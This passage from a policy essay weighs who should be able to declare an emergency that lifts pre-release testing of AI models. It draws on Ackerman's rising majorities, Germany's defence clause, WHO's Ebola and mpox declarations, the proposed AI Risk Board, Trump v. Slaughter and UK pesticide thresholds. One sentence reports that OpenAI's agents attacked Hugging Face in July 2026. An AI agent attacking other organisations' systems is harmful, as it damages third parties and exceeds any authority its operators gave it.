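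The main obstacle to these reforms is the presidential veto. Diamond considers a legislative solution almost impossible before Trump leaves office. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, adds that each party loses interest in limiting emergency powers when it holds the White House. After the November 2026 elections, Somin urged Congress to use its opportunity to begin enacting constraints (*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, 2026). Congress could more easily include an approval rule in a new AI law than add one to the existing system, because the President would not yet have the waiver and might accept the rule in exchange for it.

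### Ackerman's rising majorities

A legislature that approves an emergency once may go on approving it out of habit. Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about how democracies should respond to terrorism. Each renewal would need a larger majority than the one before:

1. After a major attack, the executive could act alone for about a week, or two if the legislature was not in session.
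2. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months.
3. The next two months would need 60 percent.
4. The two months after that would need 70 percent.
5. Every later renewal would need 80 percent.

In a chamber of 100 in which everyone votes, 50 members could stop the first extension, and 41, then 31, and finally 21 could stop later ones. An executive that wanted to continue the emergency would have to persuade more and more of its opponents, who could demand better evidence in return for their votes. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to control the committees that oversee the emergency, so that they could see that evidence. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

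Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge replied the same year in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. They objected to treating an emergency as a separate constitutional regime that a vote can switch on and off. In their view, judges and officials should keep arguing about whether each measure is lawful, and a voting procedure cannot settle that question. A large majority may approve an unjust detention, and the size of the majority may make people less willing to question the decision. Their objection also applies to a release gate, since 80 percent of a legislature could vote to waive tests that are still needed.

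Rising majorities also give a small group great power late in an emergency. If a real attack were still under way after seven months, 21 members of a chamber of 100 could end the response, or demand something unrelated in exchange for their support. Ackerman accepted some of this risk because he thought permanent emergency powers were more dangerous.

For AI, the larger problem is that the scheme would require its largest majorities too late. Most of the risk from a general release arises in the first days, when the executive acts alone or needs only half the votes. The scheme would suit repeated waivers better. For example, if an agency renewed defenders' access to an untested model every two weeks, each renewal could require a larger majority until the agency finished the tests or gave up the waiver.

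### Germany's state of defence

Under Germany's constitution, the legislature decides before a state of emergency begins. Article 115a, which parliament added in 1968, defines a "state of defence" as an armed attack on German territory or the imminent threat of one. The federal government must apply for the declaration. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, must then approve it by two thirds of the votes cast, including at least a majority of all its members, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, must consent.

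If the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot assemble in time or lacks a quorum, a Joint Committee of 48 members decides by a two-thirds majority. The Bundestag supplies 32 members in proportion to the strength of its parties, and none of them may belong to the government. The Bundesrat supplies the other 16. If an armed attack has begun and the bodies with authority to decide cannot do so at once, the constitution treats the declaration as made when the attack started.

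The Bundestag can end the state of defence by an ordinary majority with the Bundesrat's consent, so a state of defence is harder to begin than to end. In the United States, by contrast, the president alone can declare an emergency, and Congress may need a two-thirds vote in both houses to end it.

| Arrangement | Who begins the emergency | What happens if the legislature does not vote | What the legislature needs to end it |
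|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | President | It continues if the President renews it each year | A majority of both houses |
| The same Act since *Chadha* | President | It continues if the President renews it each year | A majority and the President's signature, or two thirds of both houses |
| ARTICLE ONE Act (proposed) | President | It lapses after 30 days | Refusal by either house to approve it |
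| Ackerman (proposed) | Executive | It lapses after one or two weeks | Refusal by half the members at first, later by just over a fifth |
| Germany, Article 115a | Bundestag and Bundesrat | It does not begin, except where an attack prevents a timely decision | A majority of the Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent |

Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how the Joint Committee would perform. The clause also concerns invasion, and a criminal attack on hospital software would not normally qualify. But a legislature could create a similar substitute committee for an AI gate. It could choose members from all the main parties in advance, give them security clearances, and let them vote remotely within a day.

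### What comparisons between countries show

Work by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt broadly supports the view that constitutional rules affect how often governments declare emergencies. In papers published from 2018 onwards, they classified countries' emergency provisions, including who may declare, who must approve and which extra powers follow, and compared them with governments' behaviour. They counted at least 137 countries that were under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. They treat a declaration as a political choice that should be more attractive when few others have to agree and when it brings more power.

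Such a comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a rule from the reasons a country adopted it. A country with frequent uprisings might give its president wide emergency powers and also declare many emergencies, even if the powers did not increase the number of declarations. Practice may also differ from the written rule, for instance when a ruling party controls the parliament that must approve the emergency.

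*Autocratization by Decree*, by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75 percent more likely under a state of emergency than without one. The figure is relative, so if the yearly risk were normally 4 percent, it would rise to 7 percent. The emergency may not cause all of that increase. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or uprising can damage a democracy whatever the government declares.

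Neither body of research measures whether a waiver let through something dangerous or helped people in time, the outcomes that matter most for a product-safety gate. States of emergency usually suspend rights across a whole country, while an AI waiver might allow twenty hospitals to use one model for a week. The studies are a reason to be careful about who holds a general emergency power, but they cannot show whether a legislature would judge an untested model better than an agency would.

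### A legislature can be too slow

In September 2026 Congress had strong reasons to act on AI. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the heads of several leading laboratories were calling for slower development. But according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed, and the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation.

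Some senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can stop. On September 16 Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. A News reports that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected because the requirement might apply to search engines and medical software. Paul suggested a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. On September 29 Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The next day Cruz blocked a bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

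Slower routes did no better that month. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a joint safety bill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election. In the House, a 269-page draft on AI would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that the Science Committee had approved its share in July but that none had reached the House floor by September 17.

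A bill can pass one chamber almost unanimously and still fail in the other. A bill on the electricity costs of data centres passed the House by 417 to 3 but failed to advance in the Senate, despite a vote of 57 to 43 in favour, because most Democrats thought its protections were too weak (both votes are from CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*).

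These were attempts to make permanent law, and the objectors had arguments worth hearing, so the delays do not prove that Congress would ignore an attack on hospitals. The AI safety bills would also mostly have tightened controls. The emergency powers described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would tighten them too. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The events of September do show that a relaxing clause should not depend on the ordinary legislative calendar.

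Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They could then hold hearings and pass resolutions against an emergency under the Act's fast procedure. But with every member voting, they would need four more senators to end debate on an ordinary bill, and 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives to override a veto. Democrats could therefore question an executive waiver much more closely but could not end it on their own.

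### A legislature can be carried along

Congress can act quickly when its members are frightened and agree. On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it authorised the President to use force against those responsible. The Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. The authorisation had no expiry date, and later presidents relied on it to fight groups that had taken no part in the attacks.

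The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, followed in October. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a version with more safeguards, but House leaders replaced it overnight with a text closer to what the administration wanted, and the House passed that text the same day. The final bill passed by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Both votes exceeded 80 percent, the highest majority Ackerman would require, so his rule would not have stopped the bill at the time, although it might have mattered at later renewals.

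France's experience suggests that repeated approval can become routine. Under a 1955 law, the government can declare a state of emergency for only 12 days, and only parliament can extend it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. Parliament extended the emergency five more times, and it lasted almost two years. Further attacks, including the one in Nice in July 2016, made some of those votes easier to justify, but a legislature that has just seen an attack may find it hard to say when the danger has passed.

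In such votes, members depend heavily on what the executive tells them. In an AI emergency, they would also depend on the developer. Lau and colleagues describe a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to act as a rapid-response body, assessing incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. That could help legislators ask better questions. But the caucus has no power over a release, and its industry contacts may include the company that wants the waiver.

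### The three cases

In Case A, the developer's tests need three more weeks. The House break before the autumn 2026 elections lasted longer than that, so if the law had required an ordinary vote, the tests could have finished before the House returned. Leaders could have recalled members, but the hospitals would have had to wait. If a week's deliberation reduced the loss that the model could avert from 100 to 40, supplying the model only to the engineers would still be worthwhile, because with H at 5 the threshold would be 12.5 percent and investigators have confirmed the attack. But the other 60 could no longer be averted. A standing committee like Germany's could vote within a day, or the executive could supply the engineers at once and seek approval within a week.

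Case B is harder because most members of a legislature cannot read the secret report about the rival's model. If they vote anyway, they may just defer to the officials who want the release. Legislators can also have their own reasons to believe in a threat, as John F. Kennedy did when he campaigned on the missile gap as a senator. A small committee that includes opposition members and can read the report would be a better check than a vote of the whole chamber. The committee should vote before any general release.

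In Case C, the legislature's slowness is an advantage. A developer that has missed its own launch date would have to persuade majorities in two chambers that its deadline was a national emergency, and by then it would probably have finished its tests. It might do better to ask a friendly member to add an exemption to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Lawmakers tried this route in November 2026 with AI chip export restrictions, which they sought to attach to the annual defence bill. Such an exemption could be permanent, and nobody would have to declare an emergency.

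## Declaration by an independent body

An independent body could decide within a day whether an emergency justifies relaxing the AI release gate, without waiting for a legislature's next sitting. It could consist of a few experts who stay on call all year and can read secret evidence. They would have no launch date to meet or election to win. However, a body can be easy to control even if the law calls it independent.

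### What independence consists of

The body's independence depends first on how its members are appointed. A minister who picks every member can choose people who already share the minister's view, so some laws divide the appointments among several authorities or set terms that outlast a government. Members also need protection from removal, because a member who could lose the post by refusing a waiver has a reason to grant it. The body needs a budget that nobody can cut in retaliation, and staff who can check a developer's test results themselves. If the claim of an emergency is based on intelligence, members must be able to read the reports, including any dissents. No member should gain from the decision, which rules out people who work for the developer or hold its shares, and people whose employer would profit if a competitor's release were late.

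The threshold model shows how easily this last condition can fail. If an expert bears one percent of both the harm H and the loss L, a private gain of only 0.1, perhaps the hope of a job, would halve the expert's threshold from 20 percent to 10 percent. The developer that bore a tenth of both would need a gain of 1 for the same effect.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

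The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, has the best-known emergency power outside national governments. Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

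Member states elect the Director-General for five years, renewable once, so no single government can dismiss the holder. But WHO relies on governments for most of its information and much of its money. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reproduces the treaty's amended articles, sets out the procedure:

1. A country that finds a possible emergency on its territory must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.
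2. If the Director-General thinks the event qualifies, he or she consults that country.
3. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can continue without the country's consent, after hearing an Emergency Committee of outside experts.
4. The Director-General makes the final decision.

The Director-General also chooses the committee's members, though the affected country should nominate at least one of them. The committee can therefore inform the Director-General's decision and embarrass a Director-General who ignores its advice, but it has no veto.

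A declaration leads to non-binding temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. It does not waive any safety check, so WHO's experience is better evidence of how an expert body recognises an emergency than of how it would treat an untested product. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, WHO advised countries to use vaccines within clinical studies where they could, because nobody knew how well the vaccines would work in that outbreak. A body that let hospitals use an untested AI model could likewise require them to record what the model repaired and what it broke.

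### Ebola in 2014 and mpox in 2022

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control, but WHO did not convene an Emergency Committee until August 6. The committee unanimously supported declaring an emergency, and Director-General Margaret Chan did so on August 8, by which time more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

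Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded that year that the delay was unjustifiable and that WHO's leaders had not acted independently enough of governments. An earlier declaration might not have saved most of those who died, because it would not itself have supplied doctors or treatment beds.

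In 2014, WHO was under pressure not to declare Ebola an emergency, because the countries concerned expected to lose trade and travel. When an emergency would relax an AI release gate, the party closest to the facts is usually the developer, which wants the declaration. Ebola is therefore a good example of an expert body yielding to pressure, but an AI body would mostly face pressure to declare an emergency.

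| Committee meeting | Disease | Committee's view | Director-General's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 6–7, 2014 | Ebola | Unanimously in favour of declaring | Declared on August 8 |
| January 22–23, 2020 | Covid-19 | Divided almost evenly | Did not declare until January 30, after another meeting |
| June 23, 2022 | Mpox | 11 against, 3 in favour | Did not declare |
| July 21, 2022 | Mpox | 9 against, 6 in favour | Declared on July 23 |
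| October 20, 2022 | Mpox | Agreed that the emergency continued | Kept the emergency in force |

The experts who advised WHO on mpox disagreed about whether it should declare an emergency. When the committee first met, countries had reported 3,040 cases. The committee advised against a declaration, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed (WHO, *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2022). A month later there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five people had died. Fifteen of the 16 members attended the second meeting. An ethics officer asked each of them about financial and other interests and found no conflict (WHO, report of the second meeting, 2022).

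The members could not agree, and two days later Tedros became the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's recommendation. In the press conference transcript from WHO (2022), he conceded that the scientific evidence was insufficient and left "many unknowns", but argued that the outbreak met the treaty's criteria. His colleague Mike Ryan said that Tedros was not going against the committee, because it had reached no consensus. That description is generous, since nine of the 15 members opposed the decision. Tedros made a stronger argument when he explained that the committee only gives advice and that he is responsible for accepting or rejecting it.

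In October the committee agreed by consensus that mpox still met the criteria for an emergency, as WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022) reports. The consensus made the July decision look better, though members had three more months of data by then. The emergency ended on May 11, 2023, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*.

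A committee that decided by majority would have refused to declare an emergency in July. Giving the decision to one person allowed action on incomplete evidence, and publishing the members' arguments let outsiders judge that person's reasons. The same arrangement could let a single official approve an AI release that most of the experts thought dangerous.

### The new tier of 2024

The Stocking panel had suggested an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could warn countries before an outbreak met the full criteria. When member states amended the regulations on June 1, 2024, they added a higher tier instead. The amended text that the European Commission reproduces defines a "pandemic emergency" as an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

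- The disease is spreading widely within and between several countries.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society.

A high risk of the first three conditions is enough, so the Director-General can act before hospitals are full. In the resolution that adopted the changes, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Assembly also asked the Director-General to develop a risk-assessment approach for these decisions and review it regularly with member states.

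The amended articles mostly attach the same duties to both tiers, so the higher tier serves mainly as a stronger warning. Tiers would be more useful in an AI emergency trigger if each had a different effect on the gate. A lower tier could let named defenders use the model under supervision, while a higher one, with stricter conditions, could allow general release.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

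Among American AI bills, Senator Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act comes closest to creating an expert emergency body. It would place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Commerce and Treasury Secretaries and the directors of NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency would each select at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would also appoint all the members from outside government.

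Some of these outside members would be technical experts "affiliated with developers or providers" of AI systems, and others would be experts with no such ties. The bill does not fix the size of either group, so a Secretary could appoint one independent expert and five from AI companies. Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and elect their own chair.

Members would have to disclose their relevant financial and employment relationships publicly. They could not take part in a decision from which they or their employer "would directly and materially benefit". This would exclude an employee of the developer that wanted a waiver. It may not exclude an employee of another developer, because the benefit to them or their employer would arguably be indirect. Such an employee might vote for the waiver in the hope of a similar favour later, or against it to hold back a competitor.

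The Commerce Secretary would sponsor every board member for a Top Secret clearance, and the Director of National Intelligence would have to ensure that the board received relevant information on cybersecurity threats. But the Secretary would also decide, with no standard set by the bill, whether each member should be restricted from seeing classified information, and a restricted member would lose the seat.

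None of the board's duties under the bill concerns emergencies. The board would work out how to identify models with dangerous capabilities, develop best practices, and revisit both periodically. It would not approve individual models, and the NSA would have the 21-day access period before release. These omissions are not mistakes, because the board was designed to be advisory.

### What the board would need to hold the trigger

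Congress would first have to give the board the power to shorten the 21 days, define the emergencies that justify it, and require the NSA to share its test results. The board would also need its own analysts, since the section that creates it provides only a designated federal officer to keep its records and help plan its meetings. Without them, its members would have to choose between the developer's account of the model and the government's.

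The board's procedures are too slow for a crisis. It would follow the rules for federal advisory committees, which normally require 15 days' public notice of a meeting, although officials can shorten this in exceptional circumstances. But the bill allows subgroups, and Congress could turn one into a small duty panel that votes remotely within hours.

The board's composition matters more when a vote is hurried. The bill requires a majority of members "present and voting" and leaves the quorum to the board's bylaws. Suppose three of nine members come from AI companies and would approve a waiver at a 5 percent probability of an emergency, while the other six would require 20 percent. If the evidence supports 10 percent, the full board refuses the waiver by six votes to three. If only five members join an urgent call, including all three from the companies, they approve it by three to two. Company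 experts could instead answer questions without voting.

The appointment process might also have to change. Under the US Constitution, people who exercise significant federal authority must be officers appointed by the President, a court or the head of a department, and the most senior also need the Senate's consent. The directors of NIST and the NSA do not head departments, so the people they appoint could probably advise on a waiver but not vote on one.

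### Removal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Even a well-designed American board would now struggle to keep its members in office if a president wanted to remove them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was long the standard example of an independent agency. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit on dismissal in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

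In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. Otherwise, he argued, voters would not know whom to blame when officials used the power badly. He added that commissioners independent of the President often become more dependent on Congress, so removal protection does not take an agency out of politics. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that independent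 commissions had existed since 1887 and that the Constitution does not mention removal by the President.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC, and commentators differ on how far it extends. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats it as also applying to agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious, but finds that members of dozens of commissions "likely now serve at the pleasure of the President". Ballotpedia counts about 80 federal agencies with some features of independence.

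The Court left room for a few exceptions. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose board votes on emergency lending. It relied on the bank's distinct history, which a new AI board would lack. The Court also suggested that bodies with purely investigative or informative functions might not be exercising executive power. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026) describes that space as narrow.

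An AI board that only investigated an emergency and reported to Congress might therefore keep its protection from removal, but somebody else would have to decide on the waiver. If the board decided, it would probably lose that protection, because the Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A developer could argue that granting a waiver is not an action against anyone, but the board would also be enforcing the gate each time it refused one. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) criticises this definition as so broad that it threatens even the independence of judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

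A president may not need to dismiss many people to influence an independent board. In 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit major regulatory actions to the White House for review, and the National Law Review points out that he can now enforce the order by removing anyone who refuses. A president who wanted an AI model released could call the board's chair, who would know that anyone who refused might be dismissed.

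Congress could still require a quorum or a large majority for any waiver. The Congressional Research Service describes both as options that *Slaughter* appears to leave open, though they would slow decisions somewhat. The effect of a majority rule would depend largely on how the law counted votes. If the law required four votes on a five-seat board, a president who dismissed two opponents would leave the board unable to declare an emergency, and the gate would stay in force. If it required four fifths of the members in office, the remaining three could approve the waiver if they all agreed.

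Congress should also plan for the loss of removal protection. In earlier cases the Court struck down the protection but left the agency's powers intact, so a waiver power that Congress gave to an independent board could end up under the President's control. To prevent this, Congress could provide that the waiver power lapses if a court strikes down the protection.

Other legal systems protect regulators' independence more strongly. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early, even though it did so as part of a reorganisation. The objection based on *Slaughter* to an independent AI body therefore applies mainly in the United States.

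### Capture by industry

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. This is likely in AI because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, have worked there, or would like to. A captured body might be worse than a declarant with a known stake in the decision, because the public would trust the captured body more.

WHO was accused of letting commercial interests influence its declaration of an influenza pandemic in June 2009. The declaration activated contracts that some governments had signed in advance to buy vaccines. WHO kept the names of most Emergency Committee members secret to protect them from pressure. A year later, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that makers of influenza drugs had paid some of the experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. In 2011,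 an outside review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest.

This episode resembles an AI waiver more than Ebola or mpox does, because companies stood to earn money from the declaration. If WHO had named the members and disclosed their interests from the start, critics could have checked for conflicts before the declaration had its effect. An AI board could reduce the risk of such conflicts by publishing its members' interests in advance, denying company employees a vote, and barring members from working for a developer for a few years after they leave. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, so the government would have to pay well. Even if no member had a conflict of interest, a board that relied on the developer's own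 tests could still favor the developer.

### Excessive caution

The opposite objection is that experts will refuse too often, like the official in the threshold model who feared blame for a bad release and waited until the probability reached 40 percent. The delay over Ebola shows that such caution can be deadly, although the officials there feared governments more than the public.

The best reply is to give the model only to the engineers, which makes excessive caution less harmful. Society's threshold then falls to 5 percent and the cautious official's to 10 percent, and both would approve after a confirmed attack. Congress could also require the board to answer within 24 hours and publish an estimate of the harm from waiting. Outsiders could then compare the board's refusals with what happened later, as reviewers did with WHO.

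Capture and excessive caution would not cancel each other out, because the same board could be lenient towards a large developer whose staff it knows and slow to answer a hospital network it has never dealt with.

### The three cases

In Case A, where nobody doubts the attack, an independent body would mainly help by testing the developer's claim that the model can repair the flaw. In July 2022, WHO declared an emergency over mpox two days after a divided committee met, which would be fast enough here. But the committee's previous mpox meeting had been a month earlier, and WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency over Ebola. The body would need a duty panel that starts work when the hospitals ask for help, and a rule that lets it approve supervised access while it is still considering general release.

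Case B suits an independent body in principle, since its members would gain nothing from exaggerating the rival's model. With clearances, they could read the single-source report and ask whether another agency disagrees with it, as the Army and Navy disagreed with the Air Force over Soviet missiles. They could also ask what an early release would achieve. In the United States, however, *Slaughter* would weaken the body most in Case B, because a President who sided with the officials who want the release could probably replace the members who disagreed. Outside verifiers, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, could check claims about the domestic model but would have little evidence to examine about the rival's.

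In Case C, the body has no interest in the developer's launch date, so an honest board would refuse the waiver. A board with several members from AI companies might grant it, because those members may all expect to miss a deadline themselves one day. The developer's own employees are the only members who would clearly have to step aside under Warner's recusal rule.

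## Objective criteria or discretion

Anyone who could declare the emergency has some reason to relax the AI release gate too readily or too late. A law can limit the declarant's discretion by requiring a specific fact first, such as an attack that investigators have confirmed. Or it can use a general phrase such as "urgent need" and let the declarant judge each case.

Lawyers call the first kind of provision a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official settles what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem in advance, but less to apply, because drivers and judges don't have to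 work out each time what is reasonable. A rule is therefore most worthwhile when similar situations come up often.

AI emergencies will probably be rare and unlike one another, which favours a discretionary standard over a fixed criterion. But time matters more than legal costs in an emergency, and a criterion that lawmakers set in advance saves hours later. It also tells a hospital what evidence to collect and lets a developer see whether a request is hopeless. However, a fixed criterion misses emergencies its drafters did not foresee, and people who can influence the measurement can game it. Discretion adapts to new situations, but it also makes it possible to declare an emergency on a pretext.

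Kaplow treated the level of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule can have many conditions and fit the facts closely, and a standard can be crude. But each extra condition takes time to check and adds another way for the criterion to fail.

### A forecast as the trigger

Between 2021 and 2024, British ministers added an exact number to a vague legal test. Article 53 of the EU's pesticide regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, lets a government temporarily allow an otherwise prohibited pesticide. The *Statement of reasons for the decision on the application for emergency authorisation* (2024), from Defra, the British environment department, lists five conditions: there is a danger, there are special circumstances, no other reasonable means can contain the danger, the pesticide appears necessary, and its use will be limited and controlled. The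 regulation does not define "danger".

Cruiser SB is a coating for sugar beet seeds that protects seedlings against virus yellows, a disease that aphids spread. It contains thiamethoxam, a neonicotinoid insecticide that is highly toxic to bees. The EU banned outdoor use of thiamethoxam in 2018. Ministers approved emergency use of Cruiser SB for four seasons in a row, but only if a forecast reached a set threshold. Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute, issued the forecast each March 1. Its model used winter temperatures to predict how much of the crop the virus would infect by August if growers left it unprotected. Ministers announced the threshold before the forecast, so they could not choose a number to fit the result.

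Defra (2024) gives the thresholds for 2022 and 2023, and Defra's economists later compared the forecasts with what happened to crops grown without Cruiser SB.

| Season | Threshold | Forecast | Actual infection without Cruiser SB | Did growers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9% | 8.37% | 2% | No |
| 2022 | 19% | 68.9% | 6.9% | Yes |
| 2023 | 63% | 67.5% | 1.1% | Yes |
| 2024 | 65% | 83% | 4.1% | Yes |

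In 2021 cold weather kept the forecast just below the threshold, so the condition on which the minister had approved the treatment was not met. Some newspapers reported that the government had reversed its decision, and Defra's *Reporting of the threshold for use of emergency pesticide authorisation* (2021) corrected them.

The forecast was a poor guide to the damage. In 2020, before the emergency approvals began, the forecast was 82 percent, the virus infected 38 percent of the crop, and the industry lost about £67 million. In 2024 the forecast was almost the same, but only 4 percent of the untreated crop was infected. The model assumes that growers use no protection, but they spray their crops, and in 2020 some sprays were hard to obtain. More than half the crop was treated with Cruiser SB in 2024, which may also have protected neighbouring fields.

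A threshold of 65 percent would have allowed the treatment in four of the six seasons from 2019 to 2024, and only 2020 brought heavy losses. But the minister had set the threshold at roughly the point where the average grower would gain financially from the treatment. The economists later put that point at an actual infection rate of about 2.6 percent for 2025, and untreated crops exceeded that rate in 2020, 2022 and 2024. So the criterion worked fairly well if a modest financial gain is enough to justify an emergency approval, but badly if approval should require the threat of heavy losses.

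In January 2025 Emma Hardy, a minister in a new government, changed the threshold for danger under the same regulation. According to Defra's *Statement of reasons for the decision on the application for emergency authorisation* (2025), she decided that the danger began when growers started to experience negative cash flow. The economists expected no increase in negative cash flow until the forecast passed about 80 percent. Even when an independent institute can measure something objectively, somebody still has to decide what level amounts to an emergency.

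The forecast also gave no information about H, the harm to bees in the threshold model. It helped to estimate only L, the loss that the treatment would avert. The experts objected mainly because of the harm to bees. Luke Pollard's *Luke holds debate to call out government's use of bee-killing pesticides* (2022) points out that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates pesticides, and the Expert Committee on Pesticides both advised against the approval in 2022. According to the Office for Environmental Protection's *Investigation Report* (2026), Natural England, the government's nature adviser, joined them in opposing the 2023 and 2024 approvals, and the minister granted both anyway. The environment department's chief scientific adviser took no overall position, but thought that the regulator had overestimated some of the risks to bees.

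Hardy refused the application for 2025 because of the bees. She accepted that there was a danger but found the treatment unnecessary, partly because new soil data suggested that thiamethoxam breaks down more slowly than scientists had assumed. In July 2026, long after growers had harvested the 2023 and 2024 crops, the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog, concluded that the government had acted unlawfully in both years by not properly considering protected wildlife sites.

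### Conditions that paid late or not at all

The World Bank's pandemic bonds left almost nothing to discretion. After the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, the Bank set up a fund to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak, and in 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to support the fund. Investors received interest of up to 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. In return, they would lose some of their capital if an outbreak met fixed conditions. An outside company, AIR Worldwide, calculated whether the conditions were met, so no official could grant a payment out of sympathy or withhold it to please investors.

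For Ebola, the first $45 million payout required 250 confirmed deaths, at least 20 of them outside the country where the outbreak began, according to ContagionLive's *Contagion Connect podcast tackles pandemic bonds*. Strohecker reported that another $45 million would follow at 750 deaths and $60 million at 2,500. An epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the virus barely crossed the border. A separate part of the fund, not subject to these conditions, had provided $20 million.

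Covid-19 met the conditions for cases and deaths easily, but an outbreak also had to last twelve weeks, and cases in poor countries had to be growing fast enough:

- **December 31, 2019:** the official start of the outbreak for the purposes of the bonds.
- **March 23, 2020:** the outbreak reached twelve weeks, according to Artemis, a publication about insurance investments.
- **Early April:** AIR Worldwide found that cases in poor countries were not growing fast enough.
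- **April 16:** AIR Worldwide determined that the outbreak had met every condition. The Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds* report dates this to March 31, the date of the underlying figures.
- **April 27:** the fund allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, about $3 million each on average.
- **September 30:** the last of the money had reached them, according to the World Bank (2020).

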